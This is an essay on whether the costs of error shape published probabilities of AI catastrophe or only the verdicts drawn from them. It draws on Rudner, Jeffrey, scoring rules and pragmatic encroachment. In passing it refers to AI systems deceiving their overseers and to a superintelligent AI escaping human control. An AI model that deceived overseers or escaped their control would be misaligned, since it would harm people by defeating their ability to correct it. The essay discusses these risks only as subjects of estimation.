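# Do the costs of error shape probability estimates of AI catastrophe, or only the verdicts drawn from them?

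## Rudner's argument, Jeffrey's reply and the question about AI risk

The argument from inductive risk, in the philosophy of science, concerns whether scientists can keep moral judgments out of their results. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist may accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Philosophers call the risk of either mistake inductive risk. According to the argument, nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad each mistake would be. Its best-known statement is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) replied that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can say how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who have to act on it can decide whether that is probable enough.

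Philosophers have debated this question mostly in relation to drugs, vaccines, toxic chemicals and climate models. It also arises with AI catastrophe, a loose term covering human extinction, a permanent loss of human control and mass harm from AI. Some people who study the subject publish a probability, informally called p(doom), while others publish a verdict, a categorical statement such as "the risk is low".

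Suppose two experts, Ada and Ben, each think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Their credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, is 0.05. Ada tells a journalist that AI is dangerous, and Ben tells the same journalist that it is not. They may agree about all the evidence and differ only over error costs, meaning how bad it would be, ethically or socially, to ignore a real danger or to raise a false alarm. Readers of the article will probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the two disagree about the technology.

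If all disagreements about AI risk were like this one, Jeffrey's division of labour would fit them well. Probability estimates would rest on the science, and values would enter only when people drew verdicts from them. That division is harder to maintain if the costs of error also shape the estimates.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner began by giving up some ground. Other philosophers had argued that science involves values because people have to decide to do science at all, or because they choose one problem over another, or because scientists are human and bring their predilections into the laboratory. He found these arguments frail. A defender of value-free science can answer that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that personal bias is a failing which good scientists try to reduce. He wanted a value judgment that even a flawless scientist could not avoid, and he thought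 he had found it in a short chain of reasoning:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".
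5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

Accepting a hypothesis here means treating it as settled for some purpose although it is not certain. The value judgments in question are non-epistemic, meaning that they concern ethical, political or practical matters, whereas epistemic values such as accuracy serve the search for truth.

Rudner's two examples come from quality control. One hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and the other, based on a sample, is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People might die if the claim about the drug is false, so Rudner would require much more confidence before accepting it than before accepting the claim about the buckles. Statisticians make this choice explicitly, because they must set a significance level before they can reject a hypothesis. A researcher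 who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and no theorem favours 5% over 1%.

Rudner's claim was about what the method of science requires of anyone who follows it. He left the question of how scientists behave to psychology and sociology, and said that nobody could settle it from an armchair. Later philosophers have mostly found little wrong with his logic. In *The validity of the argument from inductive risk*, Brown and Stegenga (2024) examined Joyce Havstad's reconstruction, which they considered the best in the literature. They found a small flaw that made it invalid and fixed it with a small amendment. The dispute is over the premises, especially step 1.

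One passage in Rudner's paper has become more relevant now that people discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded, before setting off the first atomic bomb, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. He also wondered why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether anyone had consciously framed the problem this way.

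### The acceptance threshold

Rudner gave no formula for "strong enough", but one follows from the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Jeffrey states in a footnote. Under this rule, we compare two acts by taking the difference in their value in each possible state of the world, weighting it by the probability of that state, and adding up the results.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A person can treat it as real or dismiss it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what people lose if they treat the danger as real and it is not. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, which is what they lose if they dismiss it and it is real. Treating the danger as real then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and dismissing it has an expected cost of pM. It is better to treat the danger as real when

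(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the probability above which it makes sense to accept the hypothesis. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Say that Ada thinks a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and Ben thinks it 4 times as bad. With F set to 1 and p at 5%, the sums look like this:

| | Ada (M/F = 99) | Ben (M/F = 4) |
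|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of treating the danger as real | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of dismissing it | 4.95 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance threshold | 1% | 20% |
| Verdict at p = 5% | dangerous | not dangerous |

At a credence of 5%, the break-even ratio is 19, so two people who share that credence will reach opposite verdicts if their ratios fall on opposite sides of 19. More evidence about AI may not bring them together unless it moves p a long way. Ada must be more than 99% confident that AI is safe before she will call it safe, a standard like the one for the drug, while Ben needs only 80%, which is closer to the standard for the buckles.

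Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, derives a more general threshold that puts a value on all four outcomes, including the two in which the person gets it right. The formula is still F/(F + M), but F and M are differences in value between outcomes. M is the difference between missing the danger and catching it, so it depends on how much good a correct warning would do, not only on how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who expects extinction whatever anybody does would have an M close to zero and a very high threshold. Likewise, F depends on how much medicine or growth would be lost to a needless restriction on AI. These are partly factual questions, so two people with the same morals can have different thresholds because one of them has more faith in regulation.

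In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied this kind of reasoning directly to AI. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from a species-threatening technology, he suggested commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per ten million flights. Read as a threshold, that corresponds to an M roughly ten million times F. One objection is that a large enough imagined disaster would then forbid almost anything, however unlikely the disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point but says it isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. His answer works only if people arrived at those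 probabilities without being influenced by the size of the disaster.

### Compton's three in a million

Rudner's question about the bomb eventually got an answer of sorts. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might start runaway fusion in the nitrogen of the air, and J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. In 1959 the writer Pearl S. Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage in which Compton would not go ahead if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth was above approximately three in one million. It was slightly lower, and the project continued. Nautilus repeats the story from the same article.

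Taken at face value, this is an acceptance threshold of the kind Rudner had in mind. It implies that Compton thought the end of the world about 333,000 times as bad as needlessly abandoning the bomb. But Buck also has Compton say that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, which, read literally, would put the threshold at zero.

There is reason to doubt the story. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense", said he had been completely certain at the time of the test, and thought Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. In an earlier published reply to a 1975 article that repeated Buck's figure, Bethe had said that Buck misunderstood Compton and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities at all. Sources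 also differ on the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a tenth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, calls the story apocryphal and gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times Buck's figure.

That paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. In Buck's telling, though, three in a million was the highest probability Compton would tolerate, and the physicists' estimate was slightly lower. The tolerance depends on the costs of error, and Rudner and Jeffrey disagree about whether the estimate does too.

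If p is close enough to zero, as it was for Bethe, no plausible ratio of M to F will change the verdict, and people can agree on it without discussing their values. Nobody has that degree of certainty about AI.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey agreed with much of this but used it against Rudner. Rudner had shown that if it is the job of scientists to accept hypotheses, they must make value judgments. Jeffrey argued that if scientists make value judgments, they cannot be accepting hypotheses. Together, the two claims imply that Rudner's assumption that science is a body of accepted hypotheses leads to a contradiction.

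Jeffrey first restates Rudner's argument with an example. Technicians test a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and find no active virus, which gives a certain probability to the hypothesis that the whole lot is clean. Suppose a sample of ball bearings for roller skates gives the same probability to the hypothesis that those are sound. One might well accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be worse. Jeffrey then replies that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify whether a physician will give it to children or a veterinarian will give it to pet monkeys, and how bad a mistake would be depends on which.

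Suppose the tests leave a 1% chance that the lot is contaminated. The physician thinks that using a contaminated lot would be 999 times as bad as wasting a clean one, so her threshold for treating it as contaminated is 0.1%, and she should throw it away. The veterinarian thinks it would be only 19 times as bad, so his threshold is 5%, and he should use it. If the scientist announces a single verdict, it will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would give the wrong answer to everyone whose problem is less serious. Jeffrey saw two ways out, neither of which requires the scientist to accept or reject the hypothesis once and for all. The scientist can give both of them the same probability and let each decide, or can make a separate decision for each.

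The example rests on a view of acceptance that Jeffrey quotes from the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, for whom "accepting" a hypothesis means choosing the action one would choose if the hypothesis were known to be true. Actions are often all-or-nothing even when beliefs are a matter of degree. Someone who is fairly confident that the ice on a lake will hold can bet a small sum on it, but a skater has to either go onto the ice or stay off. A skater who goes onto it may still be only fairly confident that it will hold.

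This is easy to miss in quality control, because everyone knows what a factory will do with a batch of buckles. A scientific law bears on so many decisions that Jeffrey thought it meaningless to speak of *the* cost of being wrong about it. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe seems more like a scientific law in this respect. It bears on whether a foundation should pay for more safety tests, whether a government should license large training runs, and whether the world should stop building such systems for a generation. A false alarm would do little harm if it led only to more tests, but enormous harm if it led to a worldwide halt. Ada's threshold of 1% might be right for the tests, and she might want a probability of 60% before supporting the halt. When she tells the journalist that AI is dangerous, she leaves out both her values and the decision she has in mind. Price's bar was for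 taking a risk seriously, which commits people to less than a ban would.

Some AI judgments are more like the buckle case. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has one action in view, and the people who assess the risk may be colleagues of the people who decide. Jeffrey's objection that nobody knows what a hypothesis is being accepted for is much weaker in that situation.

Jeffrey did not think his own position fully satisfactory, and he listed three difficulties:

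- It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly a given body of evidence confirms a given hypothesis, and philosophers disagree about what such a theory would look like.
- Even with such a theory in hand, scientists would find it very hard to use in practice.
- It bears no resemblance to science as people ordinarily know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no degree of confirmation beside them.

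The complaint about textbooks has little force for AI catastrophe, because experts do publish numbers, but the complaint about the lack of a theory has a great deal. Ada has no record of past civilizations that built advanced AI from which to count outcomes, and Jeffrey himself reports that many statisticians think that in some cases nobody can justify any numerical probability. Price is less worried, and argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, that experts have to extract them from qualitative judgment, and that there is no alternative to using them when a choice cannot wait.

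Isaac Levi later gave Rudner a different answer, separating decisions about what to believe from decisions about how to act, but Jeffrey's answer applies most directly to people who publish a p(doom).

### Is a probability itself something scientists accept?

Rudner anticipated the reply that the scientist's task is only to determine how probable the hypothesis is. To determine that the probability is p, he wrote, is simply to accept another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Accepting a hypothesis takes value judgments, so he argued that the scientist still has to make them. When Ada says 5%, the evidence might really support 1% or 15%, and an error in either direction could do harm. On Rudner's account, she must have judged that 5% was well enough supported, given that harm.

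Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's business than accepting any other hypotheses. Ada has a 5% degree of belief, and she can have it without accepting a second claim about it. Yet Jeffrey counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it, though he denied that this would save Rudner's view.

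Heather Douglas, whose work since 2000 brought the argument back into discussion, thinks Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress. If Ada does not accept the 5%, she has to give it a probability of its own, then give that probability another, and so on without end. The obvious response is that the regress stops quickly in practice, as a point from *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on unlikely disasters, helps to show. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct, so anyone who uses it should also ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. Suppose Ada's main line of reasoning gives a 4% chance of catastrophe. She is 80% confident that the reasoning is sound, and if it isn't she would say 9%. Her credence, which now takes account of her doubt about the reasoning, is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9%, or 5%. She can go on to question the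 80%, but at some point she will run out of reasons for saying anything more specific, and she can do all of this without asking how bad a catastrophe would be.

That seems to answer the regress for someone who has a definite number, but many people don't have one. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, points out that one has to know a lot to be justified in saying 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39, and recommends ranges where knowledge is more limited. A range, however, doesn't always settle whether the probability is above a person's threshold. If Ada's estimate is "between 2% and 10%", she can still call AI dangerous, since her threshold of 1% is below the whole range, and Ben can still decline to. But a third person with a threshold of 5% can't tell from that range whether to call AI dangerous.

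Ranges do not answer Rudner's objection either. In the modern version, as Parker sets it out, any estimate of uncertainty is itself somewhat uncertain, and whoever offers one implies that the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter. Whether it matters depends on the consequences of error, for a range as much as for a single number. Parker does not endorse this argument, and wonders whether someone who has represented their uncertainty as well as they can has any further duty to consider the harm an inaccurate estimate might do. She also records two doubts about whether the argument is a reply to Jeffrey. Sandra Mitchell thinks it conflates belief with action. Eric Winsberg thinks the worry does not apply to Jeffrey, who holds that people always have precise degrees of belief, which their betting would reveal.

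Mitchell's complaint suggests that Rudner's objection is weak against the claim that scientists can *have* probabilities without weighing error costs, but a good deal stronger against the claim that they can *publish* them without doing so. Ada's credence is a state she is in, and she need not have decided that it was good enough. Telling a journalist "5%", however, is an act. She chooses when to say it and to whom, she could have given a range or stayed silent, and she can foresee some of what people will do with the number. Jeffrey's picture needs both claims, because the physician and the veterinarian can only use a number that somebody gives them.

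The debate is still open. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, reports that the argument from inductive risk is now widely accepted as a good reason to give up on value-free science, but aims to make a new case for the Bayesian alternative, the family of views that includes Jeffrey's.

### What the Jeffreyan view denies

On what Parker calls the Jeffreyan view, scientists can and should assign probabilities to hypotheses without using non-epistemic values, and should leave it to others to decide whether those probabilities are high enough to act on. This view is more plausible than the claim that values have no influence of any kind on a probability, which is plainly false. People's beliefs depend on what researchers have found, which depends on what someone thought worth funding. Because people fear that AI systems may deceive their overseers, researchers run experiments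 to find out whether they do. Without that fear there would be less evidence, and Ada's estimate might be different.

Parker explains that defenders of the view accept all of this. They agree that values may decide which evidence exists, but they deny that values should decide how that evidence bears on the hypothesis. On their view, if everything researchers have found so far supports an estimate of 5%, it should support that estimate for anyone, whether or not they would mourn humanity.

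Dressel reaches a compatible result by a different route. He imagines an ideal scientist who has perfect command of the available evidence, puts the advancement of science first, and must make a methodological choice, such as whether to use a certain model. The scientist gives scientific benefits a weight of T and benefits outside science a weight of 1 − T. Since the scientist can set T to 1 and still reach a decision, the choice does not require non-epistemic values. Dressel grants that such values can, in a sense, enter the probability itself. The probability that a climate model will give trustworthy estimates of climate impacts depends on what counts as an impact, and that reflects a view about what is worth protecting. But once people have settled what counts, the scientist can work out the probability without further judgments of that kind.

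Dressel shows that scientists can leave values out, but argues that they sometimes should not. When two options promise equal scientific benefit and one is better for the rest of the world, it would be perverse to choose between them by rolling a die. Such ties are common where probabilities are given as ranges and in young fields whose future is hard to predict, and the study of catastrophic AI risk has both features. So even a scrupulous Jeffreyan could let ethical considerations settle a choice of method at what may be many points, and those choices may then affect the probability estimate.

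### Four places where values could enter

In the simple story, Ada and Ben had the same credence but different thresholds. Their quotations in the newspaper could also have come about in other ways, and the costs of error could have influenced them at four different points.

Values can enter through upstream choices, which are the choices of model, evidence, definition or method that someone makes before assigning a probability. Suppose Ada and Ben both estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe, but Ada counts a permanent loss of control with no deaths and Ben counts only extinction. Their estimates are about different things, and Ada may have chosen a broad definition because she was afraid of leaving something out. Douglas, Winsberg and Daniel Steel have all examined how values influence choices like these. Values don't have to influence them, though. Parker notes that modellers often choose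 by convenience, for instance by adding the process for which they already have computer code.

Error costs could also affect the credence itself. Ada and Ben might have the same evidence and definitions, and Ada might still think catastrophe more probable because it would be so terrible. The Jeffreyan view rules out this influence, though some philosophers argue that high stakes can rationally change what a person should believe. If Jeffrey is right about how to use probabilities, it would also be a kind of double counting. Suppose the evidence supports 0.8% and dread has raised Ada's credence to 5%. Her threshold of 1% already allows for how bad a catastrophe would be, and 0.8% is below it, so by her own standards she should not call AI dangerous. She does so because her credence counts the same harm again.

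The reported probability is the number a person states, which may differ from that person's credence. Ben might believe 5% and say 1%, for fear of starting a panic. Forecasting contests try to remove the temptation to misreport by using a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's own credence gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone whose credence is 5% and who reports 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Reporting 20% raises it to 0.07, and reporting 1% raises it to 0.0491. Such a rule gives people a reason to report their credence if they care about the score, but Ben, when talking to a journalist, cares about other things, such as avoiding a panic.

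Rudner's argument applies most directly to the last step, the verdict, which is also where Jeffrey would expect to find error costs. Even here they can be hard to identify. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into premises and labels each one factual, definitional or evaluative. It reconstructs the case made by the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk from AI as unfounded speculation, and labels his premise that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" evaluative. If the premise means that society should err on the side of building the technology, it sets a high acceptance threshold, at the opposite end from Price's. But if "extraordinary" only means that the claim was very improbable to begin with, the demand for strong evidence follows from probability theory, and a person could make it without caring about the consequences of error.

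A verdict also carries much less information than a number. Ben would say "AI is not dangerous" at any credence up to 20%, while Ada would say it only if hers were below 1%, so a reader who knows neither of them can't tell which is meant.

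## Whether the stakes can rationally change a credence

Jeffrey's division of labour depends above all on the credence being free of values. If the badness of an AI catastrophe could rationally make Ada more confident that one will happen, her 5% would already reflect some of her values, and the journalist could not remove them by asking her for a number instead of a verdict.

The case against letting the stakes change a credence is that how terrible an event would be is no evidence that it will happen. Susan Haack, whom Dressel quotes, holds that claims about which states of affairs are desirable or deplorable cannot be evidence about which ones are actual. Most people accept this about wishful thinking, and the same applies to dread. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath think the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, but even they write, in a passage that Armendt (2007) quotes in *Stake-Invariant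 Belief*, that having a lot at stake on a claim doesn't affect its probability.

Expected-utility reasoning also already accounts for the stakes in M, the cost of a missed danger, so raising a credence out of dread counts them twice. This double counting can also happen between people. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* warns that if scientists and policy makers both take social consequences into account, the resulting decisions are liable to be skewed. If a scientist raises a probability estimate to be safe and a minister then applies a cautious threshold to it, the decision allows for the same deaths twice.

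The stakes can legitimately change a credence in one way, by providing evidence about the outcome. Armendt imagines John, who leaves home without bothering about an umbrella and then learns that his sister is spending the day offshore in a small sailboat. He may now think quite differently about the chance of a storm, because if she would only have gone out with good evidence of clear weather, her trip is evidence about the weather. Similarly, Ben might lower his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because so many people dread one and will work to prevent it. Their dread is evidence about what will happen because it affects how they will behave, but his own dread alone is not.

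"The stakes" can mean either the cost of believing something falsely or the badness of its being true. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, draws this distinction and points out that there is no fixed way to calculate one from the other. Having cancer is bad and holding a winning lottery ticket is good, but if either is true of you, it is good to believe it. For Magnus, the badness of a claim's being true should never affect whether to believe it, while the costs and benefits of believing it, given that it is true or false, always should. So the interesting question is whether error costs can change a credence, and scoring rules answer part of it exactly.

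### What the Brier score rewards

Let p be Ada's credence that a catastrophe will happen and q the number she considers adopting or reporting. Under the Brier score her penalty is (1 − q)² if the catastrophe comes and q² if it does not. By her own lights, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. So the expected penalty is lowest when she reports her own credence.

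Now suppose that errors about AI matter K times as much as errors about tomorrow's rain. The expected penalty becomes K(q − p)² + Kp(1 − p), which is still least at q = p, however large K is. Raising the stakes uniformly therefore doesn't change the best estimate. But the penalty that remains at q = p, Kp(1 − p), grows with K, which is a good reason to spend more on research before settling on an estimate.

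### Weighting the two errors differently

Error costs in Rudner's sense are lopsided, though. He was worried about a missed danger costing more than a false alarm, and K multiplies both. Suppose instead that Ada multiplies her penalty by w1 if the catastrophe comes and by w0 if it does not. Her expected penalty is now

w1p(1 − q)² + w0(1 − p)q².

This is least where its slope is zero, which means where w1p(1 − q) = w0(1 − p)q. Solving for q gives

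q = w1p / (w1p + w0(1 − p)).

With p at 5% and weights of 9 to 1, q is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.95), or about 32%. The next table keeps p at 5% and varies the weights, using the ratios of 99 and 4 from Ada's and Ben's thresholds.

| Weight on a catastrophe to weight on no catastrophe | Best report at a credence of 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 5% |
| 4 to 1 (Ben) | 17% |
| 9 to 1 | 32% |
| 99 to 1 (Ada) | 84% |

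If Ada and Ben both reported this way, they would publish 84% and 17% even though each has a credence of 5%. A reader who knew their weights could recover the 5%, but people don't publish their weights alongside a p(doom).

This does not seem to show that Ada should *believe* something other than 5%, because the formula takes her credence, p, as an input. She must already have a credence of 5% for weights of 9 to 1 to yield 32%. If she then adopted 32% as her credence, the same weights would yield 81%, and after that 97%, with no new evidence at any step. Each application multiplies the odds by nine, so only credences of 0 and 1 would stay the same. A method for forming credences is useless if people who follow it must abandon each credence as soon as they reach it. The formula makes sense only as advice about what to say, given what one believes and how one will be penalized.

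The formula also shows how far double counting can distort a decision. Suppose Ada thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so her acceptance threshold is 10%. At a credence of 5%, she should not treat the danger as real, but she will if she puts the weighted figure of 32% into the decision instead. She will now treat the danger as real whenever the evidence supports a probability above about 1.2%. That is the right threshold for someone who thinks a missed danger is 81 times as bad as a false alarm, because counting the stakes twice squares the ratio.

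A scoring rule can penalize one error more than the other and still make honest reporting the best strategy. In 1994 the decision theorist Robert Winkler showed how to build asymmetric scoring rules that are still proper in this sense. Suppose the penalty is 2(1 − q)³ if the catastrophe comes and 3q² − 2q³ if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses 2, while one who says 100% and is wrong loses only 1. Yet the slope of the expected penalty is 6(1 − q)(q − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the best report is again q = p. The rule balances its heavier penalty for confidently missing a catastrophe with a lighter one for a mild miss. A forecaster who says 50% loses 0.25 if the catastrophe comes and 0.5 if it doesn't. Unequal error costs distort the best report only when someone attaches them to the score in a way that breaks this balance, as simple multiplication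 does.

### Belief and credence under high stakes

Many philosophers now think the stakes can affect what a person knows or may reasonably believe. They call this pragmatic encroachment, or moral encroachment when the considerations are moral. Most versions are compatible with Jeffrey's position. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a view on which believing something outright is having a credence above a threshold that moves with practical factors. Ada and Ben are both 95% confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe. On this view Ben may believe outright that it won't, while Ada, whose threshold is 99%, does not. The stakes affect whether their shared credence counts as belief, much as they affect a verdict, but they don't change the credence. Brian Weatherson, whom Armendt also quotes, defends a related position, on which a person's interests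 affect whether a reasonable degree of confidence amounts to belief but don't affect the degree itself.

Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, hold that practical considerations do not affect epistemic justification. They think the evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude, and that practical considerations can then settle which of these a person ought to have. Their claim is about outright belief, but a similar one about credences comes up later.

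The view that the stakes can properly change the credence itself would be a problem for Jeffrey. Gao contrasts it with the threshold view in *Credal Pragmatism*. Armendt asks whether somebody could be in a single, persisting state of mind that amounts to a stronger belief when little depends on it and a weaker one when a lot does. The standard theory of degrees of belief rules this out by construction. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory in the 1920s, held that someone with a definite degree of belief is willing to bet at the same odds for any stake, with stakes measured by what the person ultimately values.

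One reason to want Ramsey's condition is that it lets the same credence serve different purposes. In another passage from Armendt's paper, Robert Stalnaker describes belief states as general capacities that would serve our ends "whatever they happened to be". In Jeffrey's vaccine example, the physician and the veterinarian could use the same probability because it was not tailored to either of them. If credences varied with the stakes, someone with both a child and a pet monkey to vaccinate would need two credences about one lot of vaccine. Armendt also lists things close to belief that do vary with the stakes, such as how long we deliberate, how hard we search our memories and how sure we say we are. When a person seems less confident because more is at stake, one of these may be all that has changed. Armendt leaves open whether theorists should model belief as stake-invariant, but he notes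 in *Pragmatic interests and imprecise belief* that a stake-sensitive belief state would have to be complex enough to supply different strengths of belief in different contexts.

Gao (2022), in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, makes the fullest case on the other side. In Gao's example, you are buying a sandwich for a friend, and after tasting a sample you are 80% confident that it contains no peanuts. If you knew that your friend had a serious peanut allergy, you would be only 70% confident. If your friend had no allergy and you were in a hurry, you would be 90% confident. High stakes move a credence towards 50%, and urgency moves it towards 0 or 1. Gao thinks that people's credences do behave this way, and that on the whole they should. The extra doubt makes you check the label when a mistake could kill someone, and the extra confidence keeps you from dithering over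 things that don't matter. These adjustments happen automatically. To screen out every practical influence, a person would have to notice each one, including the unconscious ones, and then do calculations that even trained people get wrong.

The usual objection is that someone whose credences change with the stakes will accept a series of bets that is bound to lose money, called a Dutch book. Gao gives the example of Hannah, who is 80% confident of some claim and so pays $4 for a ticket worth $5 if the claim is true. Then someone offers her a ticket on the same claim for $4,000, and the higher stakes reduce her confidence to 60%. She is now 40% confident that the claim is false, so she will pay $2 for a ticket worth $5 if it is. She has then spent $6 on two tickets, only one of which can pay out, so she loses $1 whether or not the claim is true.

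Gao concedes that this rules out ideal rationality but argues that it does real people almost no harm. Betting behaviour is a poor guide to credence, few people meet a bookmaker who knows how their confidence will shift, and most would refuse such odd bets anyway. Gao calls stake-sensitive credence boundedly rational, meaning a sensible policy for anyone with limited time and attention.

That is plausible for sandwiches but much less so for AI catastrophe, partly for reasons found in Gao's own paper. Gao discusses people who buy $10 flight insurance because they overestimate the chance of dying in a plane crash, which Gao puts at around 1 in 188,364. Their mistake is harmless because $10 is little money, but needlessly halting a technology might cost a great deal. Gao also distinguishes lay investors, who go by their hunches, from experts, whose professional forecasting tools mean that the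 stake-sensitivity of their credences makes little difference. People who publish a p(doom), and the governments that read it, are better placed than a shopper to estimate a probability before multiplying it by the costs.

The direction of the effect is also a problem for anyone hoping to justify a high p(doom) by the stakes. Under the weighting formula, a heavier penalty for misses always raises the number. On Gao's account, high stakes would raise Ada's 5% but lower the estimate of someone who thought catastrophe 90% likely. A sense that time was running out would have the opposite effect, raising that person's estimate and lowering Ada's. AI risk involves both high stakes and urgency, and the account gives no way to decide which should prevail.

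Moral encroachment on credence is harder to define. Sarah Moss holds that a credence, like an outright belief, can be knowledge, and that moral features of a situation can affect whether it is. Moral considerations could therefore affect whether Ada's 5% is knowledge, but it doesn't follow that she should replace it with 7%. *Morality Does Not Encroach* disputes the stronger claim that moral considerations can change which credence someone should have. It argues that any significant moral effect on belief would show up in the credences most appropriate to the evidence, and that even a small effect on those credences is in tension with widely accepted constraints on credence.

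Adjusting credences for the stakes can make them incoherent. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes will occur and Ada gives each of them 25%. If a mistake about any of them would be grave, and she moves each credence towards 50% for that reason, she might end up with 30% for each, which adds up to 120%. Gao replies to such worries that there are formal models in which credences respond to practical factors and still obey the laws of probability. Such a model would keep Ada's credences coherent, but she would still need a reason to think that the adjusted numbers fit the evidence better than the original ones, and the seriousness of the outcomes is not such a reason.

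### Attitudes to risk in the starting probabilities

Stakes could also affect a credence more subtly, through the prior, which is the probability a person starts with before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule determines how to revise a prior in light of evidence, but not which prior to start with. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that the prior a person should start with depends on their attitude to risk, and that rationality permits many such attitudes.

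The idea goes back to William James, who in 1897 described believing truths and avoiding errors as competing goals in all our thinking. Someone who cares mostly about believing truths will believe more boldly, and James thought the balance was up to the individual. This works for outright belief, but Pettigrew notes Sophie Horowitz's observation that no similar argument is available for credences if the attitude to risk is part of how one measures their value. The Brier calculation suggests why. Whichever proper score Ada uses, and however it treats the two errors, she expects her current credence to score best.

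Pettigrew instead puts the attitude to risk in the rule for choosing credences. He asks which credences a person would rationally choose if they could, caring only about epistemic value, such as accuracy. Before they have any evidence, they have no probabilities with which to calculate an expected score, so they need a decision rule that doesn't require them. One such rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Pettigrew uses a generalized version, but the simple one shows how the rule works for a single question with the Brier penalty.

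Take a starting credence q of 50% or less. In the best case the event doesn't happen and the penalty is q². In the worst case it does happen and the penalty is (1 − q)². If the person gives the best case a weight of λ, the quantity to minimize is

λq² + (1 − λ)(1 − q)²,

which is least at q = 1 − λ, provided that λ is at least one half. A bold person who gives the best case a weight of 0.95 should therefore start at 5%. By symmetry, the same person could just as rationally start at 95%. A cautious person, for whom the worst case counts at least as much as the best, should start at 50%. Once the prior is in place, Pettigrew thinks, people should be neutral about risk and update by Bayes' rule. He concludes that for many bodies of evidence there is a wide range of credences that somebody could rationally have, and a narrower but still wide range for any one person.

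These are attitudes to accuracy, and ethical values play no part in the calculation. The result would be the same if the question were whether a coin will land heads. The calculation doesn't take into account that one of the two answers is the end of humanity, which is why it allows the bold person to start at 5% or at 95%. Boris Babic's 2019 theory of epistemic risk likewise connects the choice of priors with a person's relative sensitivity to different kinds of error in a credence. Ethics can enter more easily here, since someone might mind underestimates more than overestimates because underestimates can lead to deaths. But a person could also have that sensitivity for no ethical reason.

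Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give the physician and the veterinarian the probability that the evidence supports. If Pettigrew is right, they instead get the probability that the evidence supports for someone as bold as this scientist, and a different scientist could have given them another number without making a mistake. This is a problem for Jeffrey even though no ethical value has influenced the number.

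Starting points matter less when the evidence is stronger. Suppose Ada starts at 20% and Ben at 1%. If they see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, Ada moves to 33% and Ben to 2%. If the evidence is 10,000 times as likely, both end up at 99% or more, and their starting points hardly matter. Researchers have no evidence nearly that strong about AI catastrophe, so the differences between starting points mostly remain.

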